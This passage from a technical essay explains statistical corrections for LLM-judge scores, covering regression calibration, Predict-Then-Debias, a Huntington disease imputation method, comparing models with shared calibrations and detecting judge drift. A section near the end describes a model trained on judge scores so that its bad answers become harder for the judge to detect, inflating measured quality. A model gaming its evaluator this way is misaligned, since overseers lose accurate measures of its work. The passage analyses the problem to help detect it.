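Their framework also shows what to predict for the best precision. The slope depends on the averages of HY and H², so the version for a missing covariate in Dell and Rambachan's lecture uses separate predictions of H and H². Squaring the calibrated score would underestimate H² on average. For answers that the judge scores 4, it gives 3.4² = 11.56, but the average squared rating is 11.56 + 0.70 = 12.26. The predictions can use every variable in the regression, including Y, because the rated answers correct any bias this causes.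 For the company, the gain in precision over tuned Predict-Then-Debias would probably be small, since ratings rise almost linearly with scores and helpfulness explains little of why users return.

A user's decision to return probably depends on all the answers they received, so the natural covariate is the average helpfulness of those answers. But raters label single answers, and most correction methods need labels for the variable used in the regression. If raters scored one answer for each sampled user, that rating would be a noisy measure of the user's average, and even the slope estimated from human ratings would be too small. The company could have raters score every answer a sampled user received, or use Carlson and Dell's extension, which corrects averages and other aggregates with labels for individual items.

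### Choosing between the two methods

The table compares the methods for the company's 2,000 users. The standard errors assume no tone effect.

| Method | Needs Y for the rated answers | Standard error | Large-sample slope without a tone effect | Large-sample slope with a tone effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | No | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.087 |
| Human ratings alone | Yes | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
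| Regression calibration | No | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Tuned Predict-Then-Debias | Yes | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Regression calibration is more precise than Predict-Then-Debias because it makes the additional assumption that the error is nondifferential. Under that assumption, the relation between S and Y among all 2,000 users is evidence about β, and the human ratings are needed only to convert it to the right scale. Regression calibration gives the company an estimate as precise as one from more than 600 human ratings. The Predict-Then-Debias estimate is as precise as one from about 310, and unlimited judge scores would raise this only to about 330.

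The extra precision is worth having only if the assumption nearly holds. If warm answers raised the chance of a return by about 7 percentage points instead of 15, the two methods would have about the same typical error. With a larger effect, Predict-Then-Debias is more accurate. The company can run both methods and bootstrap the difference between their estimates. A large difference would suggest differential error, but a small one isn't reassuring, because with 200 ratings this check would detect the original 15-point effect only about one time in three.

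Predict-Then-Debias should therefore be the default when the company knows Y for the rated answers. Often it won't, for example because the raters scored answers to test prompts that no user saw, so there was no outcome to record. Regression calibration still works with such a sample if ratings and scores are related in the same way for real users, but the company can't run the outcome test. Without any rated answers, any correction has to assume something about the judge's errors, which Dell and Rambachan find are strongly correlated across models and prompts.

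The methods also differ in what they estimate. In a logistic regression, regression calibration gives only an approximate slope, though the error is about 2% for an effect as small as the company's. Predict-Then-Debias avoids this error because it estimates the slope that the same logistic regression would give with human ratings. It therefore keeps any shrinkage caused by noise in those ratings, which regression calibration can avoid if the noise is unrelated to the judge's scores and to Y.

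## A semiparametric correction for imputed covariates, and when a judge could use it

Regression calibration requires nondifferential error, and Predict-Then-Debias requires rated answers with known outcomes. ACE imputation ("active correction for error in imputation"), which Grosser and colleagues developed for Huntington disease, seems to require neither. It allows the imputation error to follow any distribution and stays unbiased even when the imputation model is wrong.

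The printed formulas show that the method is robust to bad imputations because it ignores the imputed values. An evaluator with 200 human ratings and 1,800 judge scores would want that robustness, but the method would ignore the judge scores.

### The model for Huntington disease

Researchers who plan a clinical trial want to measure something that worsens quickly in untreated patients, because a drug's effect is then easier to detect. Patients join studies at different stages of the disease, so Grosser and colleagues model each measure by how far the patient is from diagnosis:

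Yᵢⱼ = α(tᵢⱼ − Xᵢ) + βZᵢⱼ + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here Yᵢⱼ is person i's result at visit j, tᵢⱼ is the time of the visit and Xᵢ is the time of diagnosis, both in years since the person joined the study. The coefficient α is the change in the result per year. Z stands for covariates such as age and education, and ε is normally distributed noise. The random intercept bᵢ raises or lowers all of person i's results by the same amount. The general version also lets the effects of some covariates differ between people.

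The missing diagnosis times (858 of 1,102) are "right-censored", which means that X is known only to be later than the censoring time C, when researchers last saw the person. The expected times that replace them, X̂, come from a Cox model, a standard model for the time until an event, which uses genetic risk and the motor and cognitive scores at the first visit. Substituting X = X̂ + U into the model, with U = 0 for people whose diagnosis time is known, gives

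Yᵢⱼ = α(tᵢⱼ − X̂ᵢ) + βZᵢⱼ + (bᵢ − αUᵢ) + εᵢⱼ.

The imputation error enters in the same way as the random intercept, as one unknown number that applies to all of a person's visits.

### The estimating equation

Standard software for such models assumes that the random intercept is normally distributed. Garcia and Ma (2016), in *Optimal Estimator for Logistic Model with Distribution-free Random Intercept*, developed an estimator for logistic regression that needs no model of the intercept's distribution. It allows the intercept to be related to the covariates and still has the smallest variance possible under those conditions. Grosser and colleagues extend the approach to a linear model with two unknown quantities, b and U.

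They take the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each parameter, which averages zero at the true values, and subtract its expected value given the total of the person's results. Once that total is known, the pattern of results across visits no longer depends on b or U, so neither appears in the difference. In most problems of this kind, finding the term to subtract requires solving an unstable equation, but when the noise is normal, the term has a simple formula.

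The estimates of α, β and the noise variance σ² are the values that solve

Σᵢ [Δᵢ ψ(Yᵢ, Xᵢ) + (1 − Δᵢ) ψ\*(Yᵢ, X̂ᵢ)] = 0,

where Δᵢ is 1 for a person with a known diagnosis time and 0 for a censored one. In the equation for α, each censored person contributes, apart from a factor of 1/σ²,

ψ\* = (t − X̂)ᵀ(I − P)[Y − βZ − α(t − X̂)].

In this formula, t, Y and Z are lists of the person's values at each visit. Multiplying by the matrix I − P removes whatever is constant across the visits, along with any pattern that the random effects could produce. If the only random effect is an intercept, this subtracts the person's own average from each value.

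### Simulations with a wrong imputation model

Grosser and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 people who had visits at years 0, 1 and 2. The true value of α was 1. In one set-up the imputation model was correct. In the other, the risk of diagnosis depended on a covariate and its square, but the imputation model left out the square. They compared ACE with a form of multiple imputation that redrew the Cox coefficients 15 times, imputed the expected diagnosis times from each draw, and pooled the results.

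| Imputation model | Censored | Bias, multiple imputation | 95% intervals containing 1 | Bias, ACE | 95% intervals containing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.312 | 0% | 0.000 | 96.0% |
| Correct | 75% | 0.206 | 1.4% | 0.001 | 94.7% |
| Wrong | 50% | 1.591 | 0.5% | 0.000 | 94.8% |
| Wrong | 75% | 0.716 | 18.8% | 0.000 | 94.6% |

ACE clearly works in both set-ups, but the comparison probably makes multiple imputation look worse than it is. The estimates behind the 1.591 figure had a standard deviation of 6.6, so a few extreme datasets may explain much of that average. Multiple imputation was also biased when the imputation model was correct, which Grosser and colleagues hadn't expected. The simulated model had a random slope but no random intercept. With a random intercept, the competing method could have absorbed much of the imputation error, because that error is the same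 at all of a person's visits.

### Why the imputed time cancels

ACE's results hardly differ between the correct and the wrong imputation model because the formula for ψ\* subtracts each person's average of t − X̂. For a censored person with visits at years 0, 1 and 2, the values of t − X̂ are −5, −4 and −3 if the imputed diagnosis time is 5, and −9, −8 and −7 if it is 9. Subtracting the average gives −1, 0 and 1 in both cases.

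X̂ appears in ψ\* only through t − X̂, and I − P removes any constant, so X̂ drops out. With a random intercept and no other covariates, the contribution becomes

Σⱼ (tⱼ − t̄)[(Yⱼ − Ȳ) − α(tⱼ − t̄)],

where t̄ and Ȳ are the person's averages. A person who scores 50, 49 and 47 at the three visits therefore contributes a slope of −1.5 points a year, whatever diagnosis time the Cox model predicts. The imputed times also cancel in the equations for β and σ². An analyst could replace all of them with zero and get the same estimates.

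Grosser and colleagues present the method as a correction for the errors in imputed values, and their appendix proves that every term containing b or U drops out. They don't mention that the imputed values drop out in the same step. This is consistent with their proof, but it changes how the method relates to Berkson error. U only has to stay the same from one visit to the next, whereas the Berkson model requires it to average zero and be unrelated to X̂.

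The method can still estimate α because α multiplies t as well as X. It uses the change in results over time and assumes that a diagnosis one year earlier has the same effect as one more year in the study. If people improve at a cognitive test by taking it repeatedly, time in the study has a separate effect. A practice gain of 0.2 points a year would then shift the estimate of α by 0.2, and we could not detect the error from the censored data.

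The effect also has to be linear. If results depended on (t − X)², the values for a diagnosis time of 5 would be 25, 16 and 9, an average change of −8 a year. For a diagnosis time of 9 they would be 81, 64 and 49, an average change of −16. Subtracting the person's average would no longer remove X, so an error in X̂ would matter again.

Ignoring the imputed times reduces precision. In the set-up with the wrong imputation model and half the times censored, ACE's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.026, compared with 0.003 for an analysis that had every diagnosis time. Grosser and colleagues call their estimator optimally efficient, but the comparison is only with methods that assume nothing about the distributions of b and U. A method that could rely on its imputed times would also use information from the differences between censored people.

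### Conditions C1 and C2

ACE's guarantee of consistency rests on two conditions about why diagnosis times are missing, as well as some technical ones:

- **C1:** Y is independent of C given (t, X, Z). Once the true diagnosis time and the covariates are known, the censoring time adds no information about a person's results.
- **C2:** Y is independent of C given (t, X̂, Z). The same holds when the imputed time replaces the true one.

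Taken literally, C2 fails even in the simulations. Suppose two people have an imputed time of 5, but one left the study at year 4.9 and the other at year 1. The first person's true time must be later than 4.9, while the second's could be as early as 2. The censoring time therefore adds information about X, and so about Y.

ACE is still unbiased there, because the proof uses only a weaker consequence of C2, which is that the censoring time doesn't help predict the pattern of a person's results once their total is known. So people with generally poor results can leave earlier without causing bias, but when they leave must be unrelated to how their results vary from visit to visit.

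Even this may not hold for Huntington data. Vazquez, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Estimation under Outcome Dependent Right Censoring in Huntington Disease*, use data from the same study, PREDICT-HD, and argue that people may drop out because their symptoms worsen. They show that complete-case analysis and imputation by expected values are both biased when censoring depends on the outcome, and their own estimators model that dependence. ACE would also be biased if a bad result prompted someone to leave, because that person's last score would be unusually low and the decline would look too steep.

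### What the method estimates in the Huntington data

Grosser and colleagues applied three methods to seven measures of the disease. The table gives the estimated yearly change in three of those measures: a composite scale, a cognitive test (the Symbol Digit Modalities Test) and a motor score that rises as symptoms worsen.

| Measure | Diagnosed people only | Multiple imputation | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
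| Composite scale | −0.506 | −0.250 | −0.253 |
| Cognitive test | −1.258 | −0.739 | −0.757 |
| Motor score | 2.304 | 1.068 | 0.968 |

Multiple imputation comes close to ACE on the real data, unlike in the simulations. The random intercept in the real-data model probably absorbed most of the imputation error.

Because of the random intercept, ACE's equations remove the constant part for diagnosed people too, so their known diagnosis times cancel along with the imputed ones. The ACE estimate of α is therefore the average yearly change within a person, which an analyst could calculate without any diagnosis times.

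Age at entry, sex, education and genetic risk are also constant within a person, so they drop out and the method can't estimate their coefficients. Grosser and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the equations may fail to converge when a covariate and a random effect share the same pattern, as a fixed and a random intercept do. They suggest that requiring the random effects to average zero might solve it.

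The slopes for diagnosed people are about twice as steep as ACE's. If decline followed the same straight line for everyone, as the model assumes, the two should be similar. They probably differ because decline speeds up near diagnosis, as the paper's plot of cognitive scores shows. Diagnosed people received their diagnosis an average of 4.5 years after their first visit, while the imputed times for the others average 11.3 years.

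The choice of slope affects how many people a trial needs. Grosser and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 1,079 people per group with ACE's slope, and 391 with the slope for diagnosed people, to detect a 10% slower decline on the cognitive test with 80% power. They consider 1,079 the most reliable figure. That is reasonable for a trial whose participants resemble those in the study, most of whom were years away from diagnosis. A trial that recruited people close to diagnosis might need fewer.

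### What a judge would have to offer

Grosser and colleagues don't discuss automated judges, but the algebra shows what applying their correction to one would require. The answer corresponds to the person, the human rating H to the diagnosis time, and the judge score S to the imputed time.

| Requirement | Huntington disease | Judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes per item | Several visits per person | Several users who read the same answer |
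| An error that is constant across those outcomes | A person has one diagnosis time | An answer has one rating, as long as nobody edits it |
| A linear effect | Each year changes the result equally | Each rating point changes the outcome equally |
| An observed variable with the same coefficient | Time of the visit | Usually none |

A company could often meet the first three requirements, at least roughly. The last is the obstacle. Suppose many users read each answer and

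Yᵢⱼ = βHᵢ + γZᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where Z is something that differs between users. Subtracting the answer's average gives

Yᵢⱼ − Ȳᵢ = γ(Zᵢⱼ − Z̄ᵢ) + (εᵢⱼ − ε̄ᵢ).

The judge's error is gone, but so are H and the coefficient β that the company wanted to estimate.

The company could recover β only if some observed variable had the same coefficient, as time does in the Huntington model. Suppose users state in advance how helpful an answer they expect, from 1 to 5, and their satisfaction depends only on how far the answer exceeds that expectation. Then satisfaction contains the term β(H − expectation). If users who expected 2, 3 and 4 from the same answer report satisfaction of 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0, the company can calculate that β is 0.5 without a rating or a judge score.

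But expectations may also affect reported satisfaction directly. If users who expect more report higher satisfaction out of generosity, by 0.2 for each point of expectation, β would be 0.7 given the same data. The company could check for such an effect using rated answers whose outcomes it knows, but if it had such answers, it could use Predict-Then-Debias instead.

### A case that fails: one outcome per answer

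In the company's regression of user returns on helpfulness, each of the 2,000 users received a different first answer, so each answer has only one outcome. The average of a single outcome is the outcome itself, so subtracting the average from the outcome leaves zero. Each unrated answer therefore contributes the equation 0 = 0, whatever its judge score.

Only the 200 rated answers are left. If the model has no random intercept, ACE gives the same estimate of β as an ordinary regression on those answers. This estimate is less precise than one from regression calibration or tuned Predict-Then-Debias because it doesn't use the judge scores. With a random intercept, the rated answers contribute nothing either, so ACE can't estimate β.

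Collecting more outcomes for each answer doesn't solve this, because β still cancels. Grouping the outcomes by user doesn't help either. A user who receives five answers gives the company five different ratings, so β no longer cancels, but the judge makes a different error on each answer, and those errors also stay in the regression. The same problem can arise when two models answer the same prompt, because the judge scores two different texts.

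### A case that works: comparing outcomes of the same answer

Subtracting the average is useful when the company wants to estimate the effect of something other than the rating. Suppose it publishes its answers in a help centre and is gradually introducing a new interface. It wants to know whether the new interface reduces the minutes that readers later spend on the phone with support. Each extra rating point saves 2 minutes and the new interface saves 1, but the company showed its better answers in the new interface more often. Two of the answers look like this:

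| | Human rating | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 6 minutes (20 readers) | 5 minutes (80 readers) |
| Answer B | 2 | 10 minutes (80 readers) | 9 minutes (20 readers) |

Readers average 5.8 minutes with the new interface and 9.2 with the old one, so the new interface seems to save 3.4 minutes. Most of that difference comes from the quality of the answers. If the judge gave both answers a score of 4, adjusting for the score would still give a saving of 3.4 minutes.

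Comparing readers of the same answer correctly gives a saving of 1 minute each for A and B, and it requires no human ratings or judge scores. The company doesn't need special software, since an ordinary regression that gives every answer its own intercept, which economists call a fixed-effects regression, produces the same estimate. The effect of helpfulness doesn't have to be linear, because any function of H is constant for a given answer.

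The same approach would show whether answers go out of date. If people spend 6 minutes on the phone after reading an answer in the first week, 6.5 in the second and 7 in the third, that answer contributes a slope of half a minute a week, however wrong its judge score is.

This works only if the answer stays the same. Suppose somebody rewrites each answer while moving it to the new interface and raises its rating by half a point. That saves another minute, so the company would credit the interface with 2 minutes instead of 1. Withdrawing an answer after a run of bad outcomes causes the same problem as patients who leave after a bad result. Differences between readers matter too, because the comparison removes only what is constant for the answer. Answers that appeared in only one interface contribute nothing to the estimate.

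The company would need ratings again if it asked whether the new interface helps more with poor answers. That question adds a term δHᵢZᵢⱼ to the model, where Z is 1 for the new interface and 0 for the old one. Replacing H with S + U leaves an error of δUᵢZᵢⱼ, which differs between readers of the same answer, so it doesn't cancel.

### Yes/no outcomes

If the outcome is whether a reader contacts support at all, subtracting averages doesn't remove H from a logistic regression. Conditioning on the total does. Suppose one reader sees an answer in the old interface and another sees it in the new one, and exactly one of them contacts support. The probability that it was the reader with the new interface is

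exp(γ)/(1 + exp(γ)),

where γ is the effect of the new interface on the log-odds. The answer's quality multiplies the odds for both readers equally, so it cancels. If the reader with the new interface made contact for 10 such answers and the reader with the old interface for 20, the estimated odds ratio is 0.5. Answers for which both readers or neither made contact add no information.

This is a form of conditional logistic regression, for which Oraby and colleagues found that none of their corrections for Berkson error worked. In their cancer study, the exposure errors differed between the people being compared. Here both readers see the same answer, so the error is the same for both.

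*Consistent Estimator for Logistic Mixed Effect Models* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2018) extends Garcia and Ma's estimator to effects that differ between groups, such as an interface that helps more with some answers than with others. Each group needs more outcomes than random effects, so if both the answer's level and the interface's effect can vary, each answer needs at least three readers. The analyst must also choose a working distribution for the random effects, but a wrong choice only makes the estimate less precise.

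In their simulations, the shape of the random effects' distribution mattered less than whether the random effects were related to the covariates. The usual method assumes that the random effects are normal and unrelated to the covariates. It worked well with skewed and two-peaked distributions as long as the random effects were unrelated to the covariates. When they were related, the method was badly biased and the coverage of its 95% intervals was far from 95%. The semiparametric estimator did well in both cases.

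The company, then, would use such an estimator mainly because better answers appear more often in one interface, rather than because the judge's errors have an unusual distribution. It would also need enough answers, since Wei and colleagues found that their algorithm failed to converge with 25 or 50 groups and began to give sensible results at about 220.

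## Comparing models and reusing a calibration

The judge's error cancels out when we compare readers of the same answer, but not when we compare two models, because the models write different texts. A company that uses judge scores to choose between models therefore needs a correction, but a correction that works for an average can make the comparison worse.

### A correction that shrinks the gap

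Suppose people would call 70% of model A's answers good and 50% of model B's. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for both models. It accepts 72% of A's answers and 60% of B's, so the raw gap is 0.12, while the true gap is 0.20.

The company calibrates the verdicts on equal numbers of rated answers from each model, without accounting for which model wrote each answer. As before, an accepted answer becomes 0.818 and a rejected one 0.176. A's calibrated average is about 0.64 and B's about 0.56, a gap of 0.077. This is further from the true gap than the raw gap was, because the calibration shrinks the difference between the models, as it did the difference between billing and technical answers.

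The Rogan-Gladen correction works here. When the judge has the same error rates for both models, the correction estimates the gap as the raw gap divided by J, or 0.12/0.6 = 0.20. Including the model as a variable in the calibration also gives 0.20, because an accepted answer then counts as 0.875 for A and 0.75 for B.

Sharing the judge's error rates across models reduces the number of human ratings needed. With 1,000 answers from each model and human ratings for 100 of each model's answers, the estimated gap between two models has a standard error of 0.040 with a shared Rogan-Gladen correction, 0.055 with a separate calibration for each model and 0.068 with human ratings alone. If the error rates are shared, a third model would need no new human ratings.

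Now suppose B's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge catches only 40% of them instead of 70%. It then accepts 75% of B's answers, compared with 72% of A's.

| Correction | Gap if the judge is equally accurate on both | Gap if it misses more of B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| PPI, pooled labels | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Calibration, pooled labels | 0.077 | −0.015 |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled labels | 0.20 | −0.073 |
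| Any of these, separate labels for each model | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No correction that uses pooled labels could have put the models in the right order. When a yes/no judge beats chance, each of these corrections multiplies the raw gap between the models by a positive number, so the gap keeps its sign. Rogan-Gladen also widens the gap, which makes the wrong order look more decisive.

More elaborate tests can depend on the same assumption. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test of whether a new model is more accurate than a baseline. The test controls false positives however inaccurate the judge is, provided the judge rates good and bad outputs from the new model the same way it rated the baseline's. The guarantee no longer holds if the judge is more likely to accept the new model's mistakes as correct.

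*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examines XCOMET, an automatic metric for machine translation, using Chinese-to-English data with 1,177 human-rated segments for each of 15 systems. The human scale counts errors, so more negative scores are worse. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst. With a calibration fitted to all the systems together, the estimated gap between these two systems was 1.7 points, compared with 4.5 points in the human ratings.

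Any noisy metric would cause some of that shrinkage. But XCOMET also ranked the worst system 12th instead of 15th. Noise that affected every system equally would not normally do that, so the metric probably favoured some systems over others. *Favi-Score* (2024) reports similar favouritism in automated preference ratings.

### Youden's J as a warning sign

Fiedler works out what happens when a company measures the judge's error rates on model B and applies them to model A. In large samples, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for A is wrong by

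[θ_A × (q1_A − q1_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (q0_A − q0_B)]/J_B,

where θ_A is A's true rate and the subscripts on q1, q0 and J show which model the judge is grading. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for each model and reporting both values along with their difference, ΔJ. A low J magnifies every mismatch, and a ΔJ far from zero means that the models shouldn't share a calibration.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 0.05 and a judge whose sensitivity equalled its specificity. When the judge's J differed by 0.05 between the models, Rogan-Gladen intervals based on a shared calibration missed the true gap too often even at moderate J, and more often as J fell. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared calibration gave more bias and lower coverage than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% throughout. Rogan-Gladen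 estimates calibrated separately for each model avoided much of the bias but were noisier.

By the formula, a mismatch as small as a ΔJ of 0.05 at a J of 0.3 adds 0.04 to the estimate for a model that is right 75% of the time. This is nearly as much as the true gap in the simulations.

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key takes the place of human ratings. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final choice and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as a company might when comparing a new model with one it has already audited. Gaps in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

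| Subject and judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.007 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.142 |
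| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.133 |

Gemma 3 beat Qwen in biology by about 5 points. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 13 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The separate Rogan-Gladen interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful.

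PPI++ got the sign right in biology, but its intervals lay entirely above the true gap. An unlucky split of the questions seems the more likely explanation, though Fiedler takes the result as a warning about very low J. PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight, so its estimate stays close to the gap among the labelled questions, and its estimates with the two judges were nearly the same.

The maths results show that reassuring diagnostics aren't enough to justify a shared correction. With both judges, the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction wrongly favoured Qwen and its intervals excluded the true gap.

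ΔJ can also miss a judge that is more lenient towards one model. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.05 higher for that model and its specificity 0.05 lower, ΔJ is zero, but the shared correction is wrong by 0.05/J. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma 3 and its sensitivity 0.06 higher, yet the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction gave a gap of 0.21 when the true gap was 0.01. The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, so comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is better than relying on ΔJ.

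A raw gap can also be close to the true gap by chance. In law, Mistral Large's raw gap was 0.025 and the true gap was 0.026. They were close only because Mistral Large, as the judge, overrated both models by nearly the same amount. Gemma 4 31B had a much higher J on the same questions, yet its raw gap was −0.040.

Fiedler advises using PPI++ with separate labels when J is moderate or high for both models and ΔJ is small. When the diagnostics look bad, evaluators should weaken their claim rather than choose the estimator with the most favourable result. The study covers only yes/no judges, two small models and four subjects, and it offers no remedy for a poor judge.

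Checking whether models can share a calibration also uses most of the labels that sharing would save. Even with 430 labelled maths answers from each model, Mistral Large's interval for ΔJ was 0.27 wide. A company with 100 ratings for each model can't show that sharing is safe, so it should use those ratings to correct each model separately.

### Two versions of one product

Companies more often compare a product with a slightly changed version of itself. The judge might seem likely to treat two such similar versions alike, but the gaps are smaller too. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that the change the judge reports is

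J × true change + p × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − p) × (change in specificity),

where J is the judge's value for the old version and p is the new version's true pass rate. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the last two terms vanish and the judge reports a smaller change in the right direction.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a new version of the model raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured pass rate would rise by 1.7 points. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, the measured pass rate would fall by 0.25 points.

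If a company assumes that the judge's error rates stay within 3 points of each other, it can calculate a range for the true change. Here the range is −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the judge's scores give almost no evidence about whether the new version is better. Human ratings of outputs from both versions can narrow the range.

### What using the same prompts cancels

Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, as Fiedler did. This cancels any error that depends only on the prompt. If a judge adds 0.4 points to every answer about medicine, the gap between the models doesn't change. Errors that depend on the answer remain, such as extra credit for length when A writes longer answers than B.

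With yes/no verdicts, a judge's leniency doesn't fully cancel when two models are compared, even if it depends only on the prompt. A lenient judge can overrate a bad answer but not a good one, which already deserves a "yes", so when A's answer is good and B's is bad, leniency can only help B. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the raw gap is J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) times the true gap, so the errors cancel only when the models are equally good.

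Using the same prompts for both models reduces sampling noise. In the example with models A and B, if the verdicts on the two models' answers to a prompt have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the raw gap over 1,000 prompts falls from 0.021 to 0.016. But the narrower interval is still centred on 0.12 instead of 0.20.

Shared prompts can also help remove the bias if people rate both answers to a random sample of them, as Arawjo advises. The company can then apply PPI to the gap itself:

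average of (S_A − S_B) on unrated prompts + average of [(H_A − H_B) − (S_A − S_B)] on rated prompts.

The second average measures the judge's error in the comparison directly.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) used matched cases in this way. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, it agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% across prompts. Some of that range may be due to chance, since there were only 48 answers per prompt.

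Crayton then compared prompts on the same 300 pairs of model and question. According to the scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a prompt expressing confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. Under the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference rater was another language model, so the study shows that the two automated measures give different gaps, but not which is closer to human ratings.

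The study also shows that correcting with few labels can make estimates very imprecise. For a more forceful prompt, the reference labels on the matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. Applying a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each prompt, with 48 labels per prompt, gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval of −14.6 to 19.7.

### When the judge changes

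A calibration applies only to one version of the judge and one prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that a judge was nearly as accurate with a longer prompt (96.0%) as with a basic one (96.6%), but lenient mistakes fell from 81% of its errors to 52%. These figures imply that the judge overstated the pass rate by about 2.1 points with the basic prompt and 0.2 points with the longer one. A company that switched to the longer prompt but kept its old correction would subtract about 2 points too many.

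This change costs the least to handle because the human ratings don't depend on the judge. The company can run the new judge on answers that people have already rated and refit the calibration. It needs new ratings only if those answers no longer resemble current ones, or if it used them to tune the new judge's prompt.

Providers sometimes update a judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-rated answers, called anchors, at regular intervals. Changes in the product being evaluated can't affect these scores, so if they move relative to the human ratings, the judge has changed.

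Li tested this on ratings of assistant responses and of summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every twenty new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. A stricter prompt for the same model lowered some average scores by as much as 0.23.

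The choice of test matters because a company checks its anchors repeatedly. In runs on assistant responses where nothing had changed, an ordinary 5% significance test repeated after every new anchor score gave a false alarm in 75% of runs. Li's sequential test, which stays valid however often the company checks it, gave one in about 3%. The company should also replace its anchors when its standards or typical answers change.

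### When the system changes

Old anchors can't show whether the judge is accurate on a new model's answers. The company needs ratings of the new answers to repeat Landesberg and Narayan's check of whether the remainder still averages zero. The check can fail even when the prompts are identical, because a new model may answer in a style that the judge overrates. The calibrated scores for Landesberg and Narayan's deliberately unhelpful model were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, its calibrated scores were 0.065 too high.

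The company would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting an average error of 0.11 in its yes/no judge with 100 new ratings, or an error of 0.15 with 50. Errors that small could still reverse the result of a close comparison, so the company should use the new ratings to correct the estimate even when the check detects no error.

Without new ratings, the company has to assume either that the calibration has stayed the same or that the judge's error rates have, as described earlier. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) shows that this choice matters less when the judge is more accurate.

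They link each assumption to how the data arise. Error rates tend to stay fixed when the label comes first and shapes the text, as when a customer who likes a product writes a favourable review. With human ratings, the text comes first and people respond to it, so error rates may not stay fixed. The calibration may not stay fixed either, because different kinds of answer can receive the same score. For example, if a new assistant replaces short, correct answers with long, vague ones, the judge may give them the same scores while people rate them lower.

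### When a model learns to please the judge

Training a model on judge scores, unlike choosing the best-scored of several drafts, can invalidate a calibration because it changes which answers get high scores. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, and training only makes its bad answers harder for the judge to detect, so that the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 66% to 78%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the share of good answers, using the old error rates, is now 80%, and the old calibration gives 68%, although the true share is still 60%.

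Choosing among versions of a model can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose the company tries ten system prompts that are equally good, but the judge's preference for certain styles gives their acceptance rates a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest rate will be about 4.6 points above the average, and the Rogan-Gladen correction will turn this into an apparent gain of 7.7 points.

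The clearest sign of this problem is a judge score that rises while human ratings don't. After each round of training or selection, the company should collect new human ratings of the chosen version's answers. It shouldn't use those ratings to make the choice, or they will overstate that version's quality too. A second judge is a weaker check because judges share many errors.

| Change | Evidence that the calibration has moved | New ratings needed |
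|---|---|---|
| Judge's version or prompt | Different scores for answers already rated | None, if those answers are still typical |
| Model, users or topics | Remainders on new ratings no longer average zero | For each new model or period |
| Training or selection on judge scores | Scores rise more than human ratings do | After each round, from the chosen version |

The problem becomes harder to see once a company releases new versions based on judge scores alone, because it stops running the user experiments that would show whether higher scores still lead to better outcomes. Schultzberg recommends running these experiments on a random share of the approved versions.

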